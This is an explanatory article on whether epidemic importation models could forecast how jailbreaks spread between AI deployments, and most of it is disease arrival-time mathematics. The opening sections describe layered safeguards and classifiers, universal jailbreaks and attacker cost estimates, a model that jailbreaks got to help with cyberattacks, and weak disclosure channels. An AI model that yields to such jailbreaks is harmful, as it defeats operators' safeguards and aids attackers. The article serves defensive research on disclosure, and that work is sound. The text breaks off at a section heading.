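# Can epidemic importation models forecast how jailbreaks spread between AI systems?

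## What would it mean for a jailbreak to arrive at another AI system?

Epidemiologists use importation models to estimate when an infectious disease will reach a place that does not yet have it. The main inputs are how fast the outbreak grows where it began and how many people travel from there. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks can also spread, because someone who finds one for a chatbot can post it online and readers can try it on a competing product. The practical question for the companies that run these products is how much time they have between the discovery of a jailbreak elsewhere and its first success on their own system.

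### Deployments, safeguards and jailbreaks

A deployment is an AI model as a particular operator offers it to users, including its safeguards. One model can have very different deployments. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. A user may therefore need a jailbreak on Fable 5 for a request that Mythos 5 would answer without one.

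Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a typical set of layered safeguards. The developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, then screen the conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. Finally, staff and software review past use for patterns of misuse. This review requires records, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the study of jailbreaks as a reason for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

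Classifiers differ a good deal between operators. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that judges each answer in the context of its conversation, which makes it better at catching harmful answers that look harmless on their own. To save money, the system runs its expensive classifier only on exchanges that a cheaper check has flagged. A jailbreak that defeats a model's trained refusals can therefore succeed on a deployment with no classifier and fail on one with a good classifier. Reviewing logs later cannot prevent the first success, but it can shorten the time before the operator finds out.

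Jailbreaks also vary in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic adds a minor class for techniques that only unblock requests in a classifier's "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the company blocks as a precaution.

Universal jailbreaks have been common, though they are getting harder to find for some models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In July 2026, the safety non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The estimates in *Introducing the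 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) differed by more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. GPT-5.6 Sol is not immune, however. A few days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Differences this large somewhat weaken the comparison with disease, because the second AI system, like a second city, may be far harder to infect than the first.

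### Two cities joined by flights

Suppose one person in a city of a million catches a new infection, and the number of infected people doubles every five days. Each day 1,000 residents fly to a second city, so each resident, infected or not, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the trip that day.

On day 25 the first city has 32 infected people, and at that level an infected passenger would board about once a month. On day 50 it has 1,024, and about one boards every day. We can estimate the probability that at least one infected passenger has landed by combining the daily chances, without observing any cases in the second city. That probability is roughly one in five by day 25 and close to certainty by day 50.

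Four terms describe the example:

- The growth rate is the exponential rate at which the number of infected people rises. Doubling every five days corresponds to about 0.14 per day.
- Prevalence is the share of a population that is infected at a given moment. In the first city it is still only about 0.1% on day 50.
- Importation is the arrival in one population of an infection carried from another.
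- A metapopulation model treats the cities as separate populations, each with its own outbreak, linked by the movement of people between them.

Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008), in *Global disease spread*, used a model of this kind to derive a formula for a disease's average arrival time in a city. They count the disease as having arrived when the first infectious individual reaches the city. In their model, two outbreaks with the same growth rate and the same flights can reach a second city on quite different dates, because chance determines which individuals travel.

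When the disease model is applied to AI, the users of one deployment correspond to the first city's residents, those who have a working jailbreak correspond to the infected, and trying it on a second deployment corresponds to the flight. In the model of Gautreau and colleagues, contamination starts as soon as an infectious person reaches a city, so arrival and infection are practically the same event. This feature carries over less easily, because a jailbreak can be tried on a second deployment a hundred times and fail every time.

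### Four events that could count as arrival

The "arrival" of a jailbreak at a second deployment could mean that the technique becomes available to users there, that someone tries it, that it works, or that the operator notices it. An invented timeline for two deployments, A and B, shows how far apart in time these four events can happen.

| Day | What happens | Event at deployment B |
|---|---|---|
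| 0 | A user finds a jailbreak for A and shares it with friends who use only A | None |
| 3 | One of the friends posts it on a public forum that B's users read | Available |
| 5 | A reader tries it on B, and B's classifier blocks the request | Tried |
| 12 | Another reader gets a reworded version past the classifier | Works |
| 30 | B's staff come across the exchange while reviewing logs | Noticed |

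The arrival time in this story is 3, 5, 12 or 30 days, depending on the definition. Two analysts using different definitions could therefore both forecast well and still disagree by a factor of ten.

From here on, unless stated otherwise, arrival means the third event, the first successful use on the second deployment, B. At that point the safeguards have failed and harm becomes possible. Availability comes too early, because many circulating techniques may never work on B. When an operator notices depends heavily on how hard its staff are looking, so a forecast of that date would partly be a forecast of their diligence.

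Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores access to a technique separately from its effect. One axis, "discoverability", measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and other axes cover what the attacker gains from it. A public jailbreak gets the full discoverability score however little it unlocks. The scale doesn't include dates, but dating a jailbreak's arrival requires the same separation.

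The third event has two drawbacks. One is that "works" needs a threshold. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic classed as minor, yet the finding prompted the US government order that led to the model's suspension. Such a finding would count as an arrival if any bypass qualifies, but not yet if the model has to give a harmful answer. Forecasters have to specify which kind of success they are predicting and whether one lucky answer is enough.

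A first success is also hard to observe, because it usually happens in a private conversation and the person responsible has little reason to announce it. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days could not date a first success from six weeks ago. Forum posts and official notices have public dates, but those dates show when a jailbreak became available or when notice of it was given, rather than when it first worked on the system.

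A real case has this problem. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' services with almost the same wording. The first, "Inception", affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The notice lists five vendors as notified on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X, for Grok, on April 8. It became public on April 25. None of these dates is an arrival time in the sense used here, because the notice does not record when anyone first used either jailbreak successfully on each service.

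The four events can also happen in a different order from the invented timeline. B's staff might have spotted the blocked attempt on day 5, tested variations of it and improved the classifier before day 12. In that case the operator would have noticed first, and the jailbreak might never have arrived.

### How much warning an operator gets

Warning time is the date a jailbreak first succeeds on an operator's deployment minus the date the operator learns of it. In the timeline, the jailbreak first works on B on day 12 and B's operator learns of it on day 30, so the warning time is minus 18 days. It would have been nine days if the operator's staff had been reading the forum on day 3, and twelve if the discoverer had messaged them on day 0.

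An importation model could help with the first of the two dates. The second depends on who tells whom about the jailbreak, and the arrangements for reporting are poor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing partly from their own experience of testing models, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Most of those routes require a non-disclosure agreement. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether a researcher who reports it to one company under such an agreement may then tell another. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of Grok, and received only an automated reply.

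One exception is Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no such agreement and leaves researchers free to inform other affected vendors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has also brokered an agreement that lets its members exchange information about jailbreaks, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for public figures on how much they use it. Outside these channels, an operator may well learn of a jailbreak from the same public post as the people who want to use it. A forecast would be most useful in that situation, because it would help the operator's staff decide whether they have hours or weeks to test the technique and prepare a fix.

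### Existing epidemic models of AI systems

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an importation model to data on jailbreaks moving between deployments, but researchers have applied epidemic mathematics to several related problems.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) deals with a jailbreak that passes between AI agents as they chat in pairs within one system. If *p* is the infected share of agents in one round, the share in the next round is

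*p* + ½*ap*(1 − *p*) − *bp*,

where *a* is the chance that an infected agent infects a clean partner and *b* is the chance that an infected agent recovers. While infections are rare, the share multiplies by about 1 + *a*/2 − *b* each round, which makes this a model of growth at the source. It has no second population, so there is nowhere for an infection to be imported.

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) has two linked populations, but they are AI models and the collections of text that developers train them on. Machine-generated text spreads and contaminates later training. This happens over the time it takes to train new models, whereas a jailbreak can work on a model that has not changed.

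The most closely related work is *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which sorts running sessions of AI agents into epidemic categories such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Two sessions are in contact when one takes in material that the other has produced. The epidemic model separates whether a route exists between sessions from whether a session adopts the bad behaviour. Jailbreaks need a similar distinction between availability and success. The model also allows susceptibility to differ between families of AI models.

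In each of these models, the infection passes between AI systems, or between AI systems and their training data. Here, a person who has a jailbreak for one company's product decides to try it on another's. An importation model would need estimates of how often people do this and how often the attempt succeeds. Disease models can use airline passenger counts, but there is no comparable public count of people trying jailbreaks on a second deployment, so any version of the disease formula for jailbreaks is, for now, built by analogy.

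## How do importation models predict when a disease will arrive?

Most formulas for arrival times simplify a metapopulation model that Rvachev and Longini published in *A mathematical model for the global spread of influenza* (1985). The model grew out of nearly 20 years of Soviet work on how influenza spread around the USSR and Bulgaria. The 1985 paper was the first to apply the method to the whole world. It used data from Hong Kong, the first city to report the new strain, to retrospectively forecast the spread of the 1968–69 pandemic.

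### Growth inside cities and travel between them

The model tracks the number of infected people in every city. In the simplest version, where nobody recovers, the number *I*ᵢ in city *i* changes at the rate

λ*I*ᵢ(1 − *I*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ) + Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵢ/*N*ⱼ)*I*ⱼ − Σⱼ (*w*ᵢⱼ/*N*ᵢ)*I*ᵢ

Here *N*ᵢ is the population of city *i*, λ is the growth rate per day, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the travel flux, the number of people who travel from city *j* to city *i* each day.

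The first term is local growth. While few people have the disease, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of infected people rises exponentially. Growth slows later because infected people meet more people who already have the disease. The second term counts infected people arriving from other cities, and the third counts those leaving. As in the earlier example of two cities, each resident's chance of travelling on a given day is *w*/*N*. If people recover from the disease, λ becomes the rate at which one infected person infects others minus the recovery rate.

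The model greatly simplifies behaviour. It assumes that everyone in a city is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that every resident is equally likely to travel. Someone who flew in yesterday is therefore as likely to fly out today as someone who has never left.

Taken literally, the equation cannot give an arrival date, because it deals in averages. If 1,000 people a day left a city of 10 million with one infected resident, the city would export an average of one ten-thousandth of an infected person on the first day, and the equation would put a fraction of a case in every connected city at once. Rvachev and Longini dealt with this by ignoring a route until the expected number of infected travellers on it exceeded one. With the same amount of travel and a growth rate of 0.2 per day, this happens on day 46, by which time an infected person has very probably already made the trip. Gautreau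 and colleagues instead drew a whole number of infected travellers at random each day, which leads to a usable formula.

### Deriving the arrival time for two cities

Suppose one resident of a source city of *N* = 10 million people falls ill on day 0. Cases grow at a rate of λ = 0.2 per day, doubling every three and a half days. Each day, *w* = 1,000 people travel from this city to a second one.

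On day *t* the source has about e^(λ*t*) infected people, and each has a chance *w*/*N* of travelling that day. The hazard, which is the chance per day of a first arrival given that none has happened yet, is therefore

*h*(*t*) = (*w*/*N*) e^(λ*t*)

It starts at 1 in 10,000 and reaches about 1 in 9 by day 35. Adding up the hazard from day 0 to day *t* gives the expected number of infected travellers so far:

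*H*(*t*) = (*w*/*N*λ)(e^(λ*t*) − 1)

The −1 hardly matters if *w*/*N*λ is small. Here it is 1/2,000, so the −1 can go. Since people travel independently of each other, the probability that no infected person has arrived by day *t* is e^(−*H*(*t*)). Multiplying the hazard by this probability gives the distribution of the first arrival:

*P*(*t*) = (*w*/*N*) exp(λ*t* − (*w*/*N*λ) e^(λ*t*))

Statisticians call this a Gumbel distribution. Its mean follows from a general fact about hazards: the total hazard accumulated by the moment an event happens is itself a random number, *u*, with an exponential distribution and an average of 1. Setting (*w*/*N*λ) e^(λ*t*) equal to *u* and solving for *t* gives

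*t* = (1/λ)(ln(*N*λ/*w*) + ln *u*)

The average of ln *u* is −0.577, the negative of a number known as Euler's constant. The mean arrival time is therefore

(1/λ)(ln(*N*λ/*w*) − 0.577)

In the example, *N*λ/*w* is 2,000, its logarithm is 7.60, and the mean arrival falls on day 35. By then the source has about 1,100 infected people, or one resident in 9,000. An outbreak that small could easily go unnoticed if the symptoms resemble those of a common illness. For the earlier example of a city of one million, where infections double every five days, the formula gives a mean arrival on day 31.

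Any single outbreak can differ a good deal from the mean. The standard deviation of the Gumbel distribution is π/(√6 λ), or 6.4 days here, and nine arrivals in ten fall between day 23 and day 43. Travel does not enter this expression, so a faster disease is also a more predictable one. (The paper that first announced the result, Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2007), in *Arrival Time Statistics in Global Disease Spread*, labels this quantity the variance, but it is the standard deviation.)

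Gautreau and colleagues simulated two cities and found very good agreement with the formula when *w*/*N*λ was 0.01. At 0.1 the simulations differed more from the formula, though the distribution kept roughly the same shape.

Usually nobody knows the date of the first infection, but the formula can also start from a later count of infected people. If the source has *I*₀ infected people today and none has yet travelled, *wI*₀ replaces *w* in the formula. With 20 infected people in the example city, the mean wait from today is about 20 days.

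### Why growth matters more than travel

Cutting travel has a surprisingly small effect. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Mean arrival |
|---|---|
| None | Day 35 |
| Halve travel | Day 39 |
| Cut travel by 90% | Day 47 |
| Cut travel by 99% | Day 58 |
| Cut the growth rate by a quarter, to 0.15 | Day 45 |
| Halve the growth rate, to 0.1 | Day 63 |

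With 90% fewer travellers, the source needs ten times as many infected people to produce the same hazard. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, the number of infected people rises tenfold every 11.5 days, so the cut delays arrival by 11.5 days. Cutting the remaining travel by 90% adds another 11.5 days, which is why travel appears inside a logarithm in the formula.

The growth rate λ also appears inside the logarithm, but it mainly acts through the factor 1/λ in front, which scales the whole waiting time. Halving the growth rate delays arrival by 28 days. Travel restrictions alone would have to cut travel by more than 99.6%, to three or four passengers a day, to achieve the same delay.

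A passenger count that is wrong by a factor of two moves the forecast arrival time by only three and a half days. An error in the growth rate matters more. *Calculation of Epidemic Arrival Time Distributions using Branching processes* (Jamieson-Lane and Blasius, 2020) points out that overestimating the growth rate by a factor of two makes the predicted arrival times about half as long as they should be.

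The logarithm applies only if the source outbreak is still growing when the first infected person leaves. *Fluctuation effects in metapopulation models* (Barthélemy, Godrèche and Luck, 2010) describes the cases outside this range. If travel is very frequent, the first infected person leaves before infecting many others, and the growth rate hardly matters. If travel is extremely rare, the source outbreak levels off before anyone infected leaves. In both cases, halving travel roughly doubles the wait. The logarithm still applies over a wide range of travel rates, which in the example runs from about one traveller every five days to about two million a day.

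Some places delayed COVID-19 for a long time with border measures. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, cite Nunavut in northern Canada, which made people spend two weeks in quarantine hotels before travelling there and reported no cases until November 2020. They note that the Canadian places where such measures worked were isolated and had few routes in, so stopping almost all infected arrivals was more feasible there than it would be for a large city.

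### From two cities to a network

Most cities have no direct flight from the source, so the disease has to reach them through other cities. Gautreau and colleagues give every link between two cities a length of ln(*N*λ/*w*) − 0.577, where *N* is the population of the city where the link starts. They add up the lengths along each possible route and divide the smallest total by λ to estimate the arrival time.

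The method was tested on simulated outbreaks in a network of 2,400 airports. For four different starting cities, the rank correlation between the predicted order of arrival and the average order in the simulations was between 0.86 and 0.88, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Ranking cities by the number of flights needed to reach them gave 0.21 to 0.30. The method also worked reasonably well on single outbreaks, where chance matters more. For outbreaks starting in Hong Kong, three-quarters of all pairs of cities had predicted arrival times at least 2/λ apart (ten days if λ is 0.2 per day). The simulated disease reached the two cities in these pairs in the predicted order more than 80% of the time.

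Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, proposed a measure that needs no information about the disease. If *P* is the share of travellers leaving one city who go to another, the effective distance between the two is

1 − ln *P*

A destination that receives a large share of the travellers counts as close, however many kilometres away it is. Taking the logarithm turns the product of probabilities along a route into a sum, so that distances add. The distance between two cities with no direct link is the length of the shortest path between them.

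Suppose 1% of the people leaving city A go directly to C and 50% go to B, and 20% of the people leaving B go to C. The direct route has a length of 1 − ln 0.01 = 5.6. The first step of the route through B has a length of 1.7 and the second 2.6, for a total of 4.3, so the shortest path runs through B.

Distances can differ by direction. Most passengers leaving a small airport may fly to one hub, while only a tiny share of those leaving the hub fly to the small airport. The distance from the small airport to the hub is then much shorter than the distance back.

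Brockmann and Helbing estimate arrival time by dividing effective distance by an effective speed, which depends on the disease. The speed is the same for every destination, so the disease should take twice as long to reach a city at twice the effective distance, whatever the speed. This would be useful in the first weeks of a new disease, when the growth rate is uncertain. In their simulated pandemic from Hong Kong, effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times across 4,069 airports, while geographical distance explained 34%.

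Iannelli, Koher and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks*, showed how this measure follows from the Gumbel formula. If residents of every city leave at the same rate α per day, the length of a link in the formula of Gautreau and colleagues becomes

δ − ln *P*, where δ = ln(λ/α) − 0.577

Brockmann and Helbing's measure is the special case δ = 1, which is correct if the disease grows about five times as fast as residents leave. Otherwise an extra stop should add more or less than 1 to a route's length. Suppose A is the source city from the worked example, and 1% of the residents of both A and B leave each day. The 1% of A's departing passengers who go to C are then the same 1,000 travellers a day as before. With λ = 0.2, δ is 2.4, the direct route has a length of 7.0 and the route through B has a length of 7.1. Dividing by λ gives 35 and 36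 days, so the route through B loses its clear advantage. The order in which cities receive a disease can therefore depend on its growth rate, at least when two routes are similar in length.

### More than one route

Using only the shortest path makes arrival look later than it is, because the disease can take any of the routes and the first success counts. Gautreau and colleagues combine routes of lengths *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on into a single length *D* with the rule

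e^(−*D*) = e^(−*D*₁) + e^(−*D*₂) + …

In the example, the routes of length 7.0 and 7.1 combine to 6.4, which brings the predicted mean arrival forward to day 32. This is still somewhat too late, because the estimate for a route through B assumes that B's outbreak grows from a single imported case, but more infected people keep arriving from A.

A large network has too many possible paths to list. Iannelli and colleagues instead sum over every possible walk between two cities, including walks that visit the same city twice, which makes the sum a standard matrix calculation. Walks with many steps contribute little, because each step multiplies their weight by e^(−δ) as well as by the share of travellers who take it. In a simulated outbreak from São Paulo, the shortest path explained 96% of the variation in arrival times, and the measure that includes all walks explained 99%.

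When a disease can spread along many parallel routes, it can reach a distant city earlier, on average, than any given city along the way. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius found this in a simulated network where travel was fairly frequent and travellers could reach the distant city only through one of 80 intermediate cities, each with an equal share of the traffic. The disease had to pass through one of the 80, but most of the others could still be free of it when it reached the distant city.

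It is also easier to forecast when a disease will arrive than by which route. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Pooling Mobility Obscures Epidemic Invasion Routes*, study models that add air travel and commuting together. The combined figure preserves the total number of imported infections, which an arrival-time formula uses, but researchers cannot in general use it to identify the route that brought them. The first route to establish the disease is not necessarily the busiest.

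### When growth is random too

The Gumbel formula treats travel as random but assumes the source outbreak grows smoothly from the first case. Real outbreaks are more erratic at the start. One person may infect three others within two days, or nobody for a week, and a slow start delays all later spread.

Jamieson-Lane and Blasius account for this with a branching process, in which each infected person independently infects others, recovers or travels at random moments. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and μ the rate of recovery, so that λ = β − μ. Let *S* be the probability that the disease has not reached the second city by time *t*, starting from one infected person in the first. In the first instant, four things can happen:

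- The person infects someone else. There are now two independent chains of infection and both have to miss the second city, so the probability becomes *S*².
- The person recovers. The disease is gone and the probability becomes 1.
- The person travels to the second city. The disease has arrived and the probability becomes 0.
- Nothing happens, and the probability is still *S*.

Weighting each outcome by its rate gives an equation for how *S* changes over time:

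d*S*/d*t* = β(*S*² − *S*) + μ(1 − *S*) − (*w*/*N*)*S*

A network needs one such equation for each possible starting city, with an extra term for trips to the other cities. Solving these equations together by computer gives the full distribution of arrival times, with every route included. This distribution closely matched simulations, even on networks designed to be difficult.

For two cities, rare travel and no recovery, the mean arrival time is approximately (1/λ) ln(*N*λ/*w*). The formula no longer includes the −0.577, which moves the mean in the worked example from day 35 to day 38. The distribution is now approximately logistic, with a standard deviation of π/(√3 λ), or about 9 days instead of 6.4. The additional uncertainty comes almost entirely from the first few infections. If an outbreak starts with many cases, the random variation in their early spread averages out and the Gumbel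 distribution applies again. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius consider that distribution valid from about 100 initial cases, and find noticeable errors with five or fewer.

If the model includes recovery, the source outbreak may die out before any infected person travels. The average arrival time is then infinite because some outbreaks never arrive, so Jamieson-Lane and Blasius calculate the average only for outbreaks that do arrive.

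### Arrival is not the same as an outbreak

An infected traveller may recover without infecting anyone, or infect one person who then infects nobody. The chance that transmission dies out early like this depends on the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. In the simple model here, R₀ = β/μ.

Let *q* be the probability that a chain of infection starting from one person dies out. That person either recovers first, with probability μ/(β + μ), or infects someone first, with probability β/(β + μ). In the second case two chains have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

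*q* = μ/(β + μ) + (β/(β + μ)) *q*²

If R₀ is above 1, the relevant solution is *q* = μ/β, or 1/R₀, so each imported case has a probability of 1 − 1/R₀ of starting a lasting outbreak. Barthélemy and colleagues show that multiplying the travel flux by this factor turns a forecast of the first arrival into a forecast of the first outbreak. They assume that imported cases are rare enough for each to start an outbreak or die out independently of the others.

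This correction is also inside the logarithm, so it is often small. If R₀ is 3, two-thirds of imported cases start an outbreak, and with λ = 0.2 the correction delays the mean arrival date by two days. If R₀ is 1.2 and the growth rate is the same, only one imported case in six starts an outbreak, and the delay is nine days.

A source outbreak might end without ever reaching the second city, but in a large epidemic this is likely only if very few people travel. With R₀ = 3 and an average infection lasting ten days, which again gives λ = 0.2, about 94% of the source city eventually catches the disease. At 1,000 travellers a day, roughly 9,400 infected people would make the trip over the whole epidemic. Travel would have to fall to about one passenger every two weeks for the second city to have an even chance of never receiving an infected person.

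The delay before anyone notices an outbreak is usually longer than the delay between the disease's arrival and the outbreak. At a growth rate of λ = 0.2 per day, a local outbreak takes about 20 days to grow from one case to 50. Arino and colleagues modelled this period by separating detected from undetected cases and by including people who are infected but not yet infectious, who can pass a screening test before departure. In their model, border measures triggered by the first local detection almost always came too late because undetected cases had already arrived. Monitoring the outbreak at its source gave the authorities more time to act.

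### What the formulas assume

The two-city formula and its extensions rest on six main assumptions:

1. The outbreak at the source grows exponentially until the first infected person leaves. This is reasonable early on in a large city. It fails in small populations, which run out of people to infect. When Jamieson-Lane and Blasius simulated places with about 18 susceptible people each, similar in size to a hospital ward, their predictions became inaccurate.

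2. Travel is rare relative to growth, so that *w*/*N*λ is much smaller than 1. Otherwise the first infected person may leave before the outbreak has grown. A disease that spreads slowly over many years, such as HIV, can break this assumption even with ordinary amounts of travel. The full branching-process equation does not need it, but the short formulas do.

3. Infected people travel independently of each other and as often as everyone else. If they travelled only in groups of ten, there would be a tenth as many chances of an arrival, and the mean date in the example would move back by 11.5 days. If half of them felt too ill to fly, it would move back by three and a half.

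4. Travel fluxes are known and stable. Moderate errors do little harm, and Jamieson-Lane and Blasius still got good predictions in simulations after changing the traffic on some routes by a factor of ten. Their method can also handle changes that follow a known schedule. Border closures in response to the outbreak itself are harder, because travel then depends on how the disease spreads.

5. The disease has a single origin. Babazadeh, Safaeesirat and Ghanbarnejad (2024), in *The big bang of an epidemic*, point out that a disease can enter a country from abroad in several places. A city that looks far from the first known outbreak may be close to a second one that nobody has included in the model.

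6. People at the destination are susceptible. A first arrival doesn't depend on this, but an outbreak does. If R₀ is 3 and half the residents are immune, an infected traveller infects 1.5 people on average instead of 3, and the chance of starting an outbreak falls from two in three to one in three. If more than two-thirds are immune, infected travellers may keep arriving without ever causing a large outbreak.

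## How well have these models forecast real epidemics?

The models' predicted arrival dates were much less accurate for SARS in 2003, H1N1 influenza in 2009 and COVID-19 than for simulated outbreaks. A close match with simulations is weak evidence of accuracy in real epidemics, because the simulations use the same assumptions as the formulas. In real epidemics, people change their travel plans, governments close borders and nobody records when the first infected traveller lands. In January 2020, the models were more useful for estimating how many people in Wuhan had the new disease.

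### SARS and H1N1 influenza

Brockmann and Helbing compared their effective distance, which is based on shares of air passengers, with the dates on which H1N1 reached 140 countries and SARS reached 29. They combined the airports into a network of 189 countries, measured distances from Mexico for H1N1 and from China for SARS, and dated H1N1's arrival by each country's first confirmed case. Distance in kilometres explained only 4% of the variation in H1N1 arrival dates. They saw a clear linear relationship between effective distance and arrival dates in both epidemics, but in the main text they report the share of variation explained only for their simulated pandemic.

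Jamieson-Lane and Blasius repeated the comparison using flight and epidemic data that Brockmann gave them. They could not reproduce the published graphs and found far more scatter. Effective distance and their own branching-process method gave broadly similar predictions, which explained about 55% of the variation in arrival dates for H1N1 and less than 30% for SARS.

A model that explains 55% of the variation in arrival dates still makes large errors, typically about a third smaller than those from guessing the average date for every country. For a model that explains 30%, the errors are about a sixth smaller. Both percentages come from models fitted after the epidemics, when the dates were known, so a forecast made at the start would probably have done worse.

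SARS in South Korea is one example. By both methods, South Korea is closer to China than the United States is. Yet SARS was recorded in the United States 54 days after the first reports from China, and in South Korea 160 days after them.

Jamieson-Lane and Blasius do not know why their graphs differ from the published ones, but they think the gap between the models and the real epidemics is more likely to come from the model itself than from errors in the recorded arrival dates. Wrong passenger numbers are an unlikely explanation, because the share of travellers going from China to South Korea would have to be about a hundred times smaller to account for the late arrival there. Chance alone does not explain the gap either, because the scatter is larger than the randomness in their model would produce.

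The original article gives some support to the lower figure for SARS. Brockmann and Helbing also tried to identify where each epidemic began by treating each country as the source and checking how closely arrival dates followed distance from it. The best match was Mexico for H1N1 and China for SARS, and both were correct. But the scale of the SARS chart only goes up to a correlation of about 0.5, which would explain about 25% of the variation.

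### The order of arrival is easier to predict than the dates

Suppose 800 people a day fly from the source of an outbreak to one city and 200 to another. At any moment, the first city is four times as likely as the second to receive an infected traveller, so it has an 80% chance of receiving the disease first. This probability doesn't depend on the outbreak's growth rate or the date of the first infection, but a forecast of the arrival dates requires both.

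Early in 2020, nobody knew the growth rate of COVID-19 well. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* reports doubling times of 6.4 to 7.4 days from published studies and 2.9 to 4.6 days from two preprints. In the earlier example of a city of 10 million people, a doubling time of 2.9 days gives a mean arrival on day 30, and one of 7.4 days gives day 67. Ranking destinations by passenger numbers would give the same order in both cases.

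In simulations, Jamieson-Lane and Blasius predicted arrival times using growth and travel rates that were wrong by a factor of five. The predicted dates were wrong, but the relative arrival times were almost as accurate in eight of the nine combinations they tried. A slow start at the source also has little effect on the predicted order of arrival, because it delays arrival everywhere.

Some questions, such as where an outbreak began, can be answered from the pattern of spread alone. In 2011, contaminated sprouts caused an *E. coli* outbreak in Germany with about 4,000 cases. Brockmann and Helbing later applied their method to four weekly snapshots of the outbreak, using modeled food shipments between 412 districts instead of flights. In three of the snapshots, the method identified the correct district as the most likely source, although some other districts scored nearly as well.

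The predicted order of arrival can still be badly wrong in real epidemics, as the SARS dates for South Korea and the United States show. Chance also often decides which of two places with similar traffic gets the disease first. If two cities receive 550 and 450 travellers a day, even a perfect model would predict their order correctly only 55% of the time.

### Estimating the size of an outbreak from exported cases

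If researchers know the size of an outbreak and the volume of travel, they can calculate how many infected people to expect abroad. In January 2020 they ran this calculation backwards. By January 16, Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases of a new pneumonia, and Thailand and Japan had detected three more in travellers from the city. Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, worked out how large the outbreak would have to be to export three cases:

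1. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people, and 3,301 passengers a day flew abroad from it. Each person's daily chance of flying abroad was therefore about 1 in 5,760.
2. About ten days passed between a person's infection and the detection of the case. An infected person had ten days in which to fly out and be counted abroad, so the chance of this was about 1 in 576.
3. If one case in 576 turns up abroad, three cases abroad imply about 1,730 cases in total.

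The statistical version of the calculation gave an estimate of 1,723. The 95% interval is wide because the estimate is based on only three people, and the estimate also depends on the other inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Estimated cases (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,723 (427–4,471) |
| Two exported cases instead of three | 1,149 (190–3,549) |
| Four exported cases | 2,298 (712–5,341) |
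| Airport serves 11 million people | 996 (246–2,586) |
| Detection after 8 days | 2,155 (535–5,590) |

The method doesn't need a growth rate, but it also has no logarithm to reduce the effect of errors in the travel figures. If the true number of travellers was half as large, the estimate would double. The estimate is also inversely proportional to the time window. *The Extent of Transmission of Novel Coronavirus in Wuhan, China, 2020* used 12.5 days in a similar calculation, and using that window here would lower the estimate from 1,723 to about 1,400.

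The estimates were precise enough for the decision at hand. Even the lowest number in the table, 190, is more than four times the 44 cases that countries had reported in total, and the estimates covered only illness serious enough to need hospital care. Imai and colleagues recommended wider surveillance of pneumonia patients and warned that sustained spread between people could not be ruled out.

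Five days later, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) raised the estimate to 4,000 (range 1,000 to 9,700), based on seven exported cases. Confirmed cases in China had meanwhile increased tenfold, to 440. The researchers cautioned that the outbreak had not necessarily doubled in a week, because the numbers were small and countries reported cases late. Exported cases could therefore reveal a large hidden outbreak before they could reveal its growth rate, which is needed to forecast arrival dates.

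Nobody knows the true number of infections in Wuhan, so researchers can compare these estimates only with other estimates. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* used a model of transmission and travel to estimate 6,733 infections between January 1 and 18, within the 1,700 to 7,800 range it reports for travel-based estimates. The agreement is weaker than it appears because the 6,733 figure includes all infections, even mild ones.

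Estimates for the following week differed far more. Published figures in the systematic review range from 12,400 infections by January 22 to 75,815 by January 25. *Estimating the prevalence and risk of COVID-19 among international travelers and evacuees* gave a still higher figure of about 140,000. It extrapolated this from an estimate that 1.3% of international travellers, excluding those bound for Thailand, carried the virus in the four days before Wuhan's travel ban. The total implies that this share was applied to a population of around 11 million. Applying it to the 19 million people the airport served would give nearly 250,000.

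### Finding places that had missed cases

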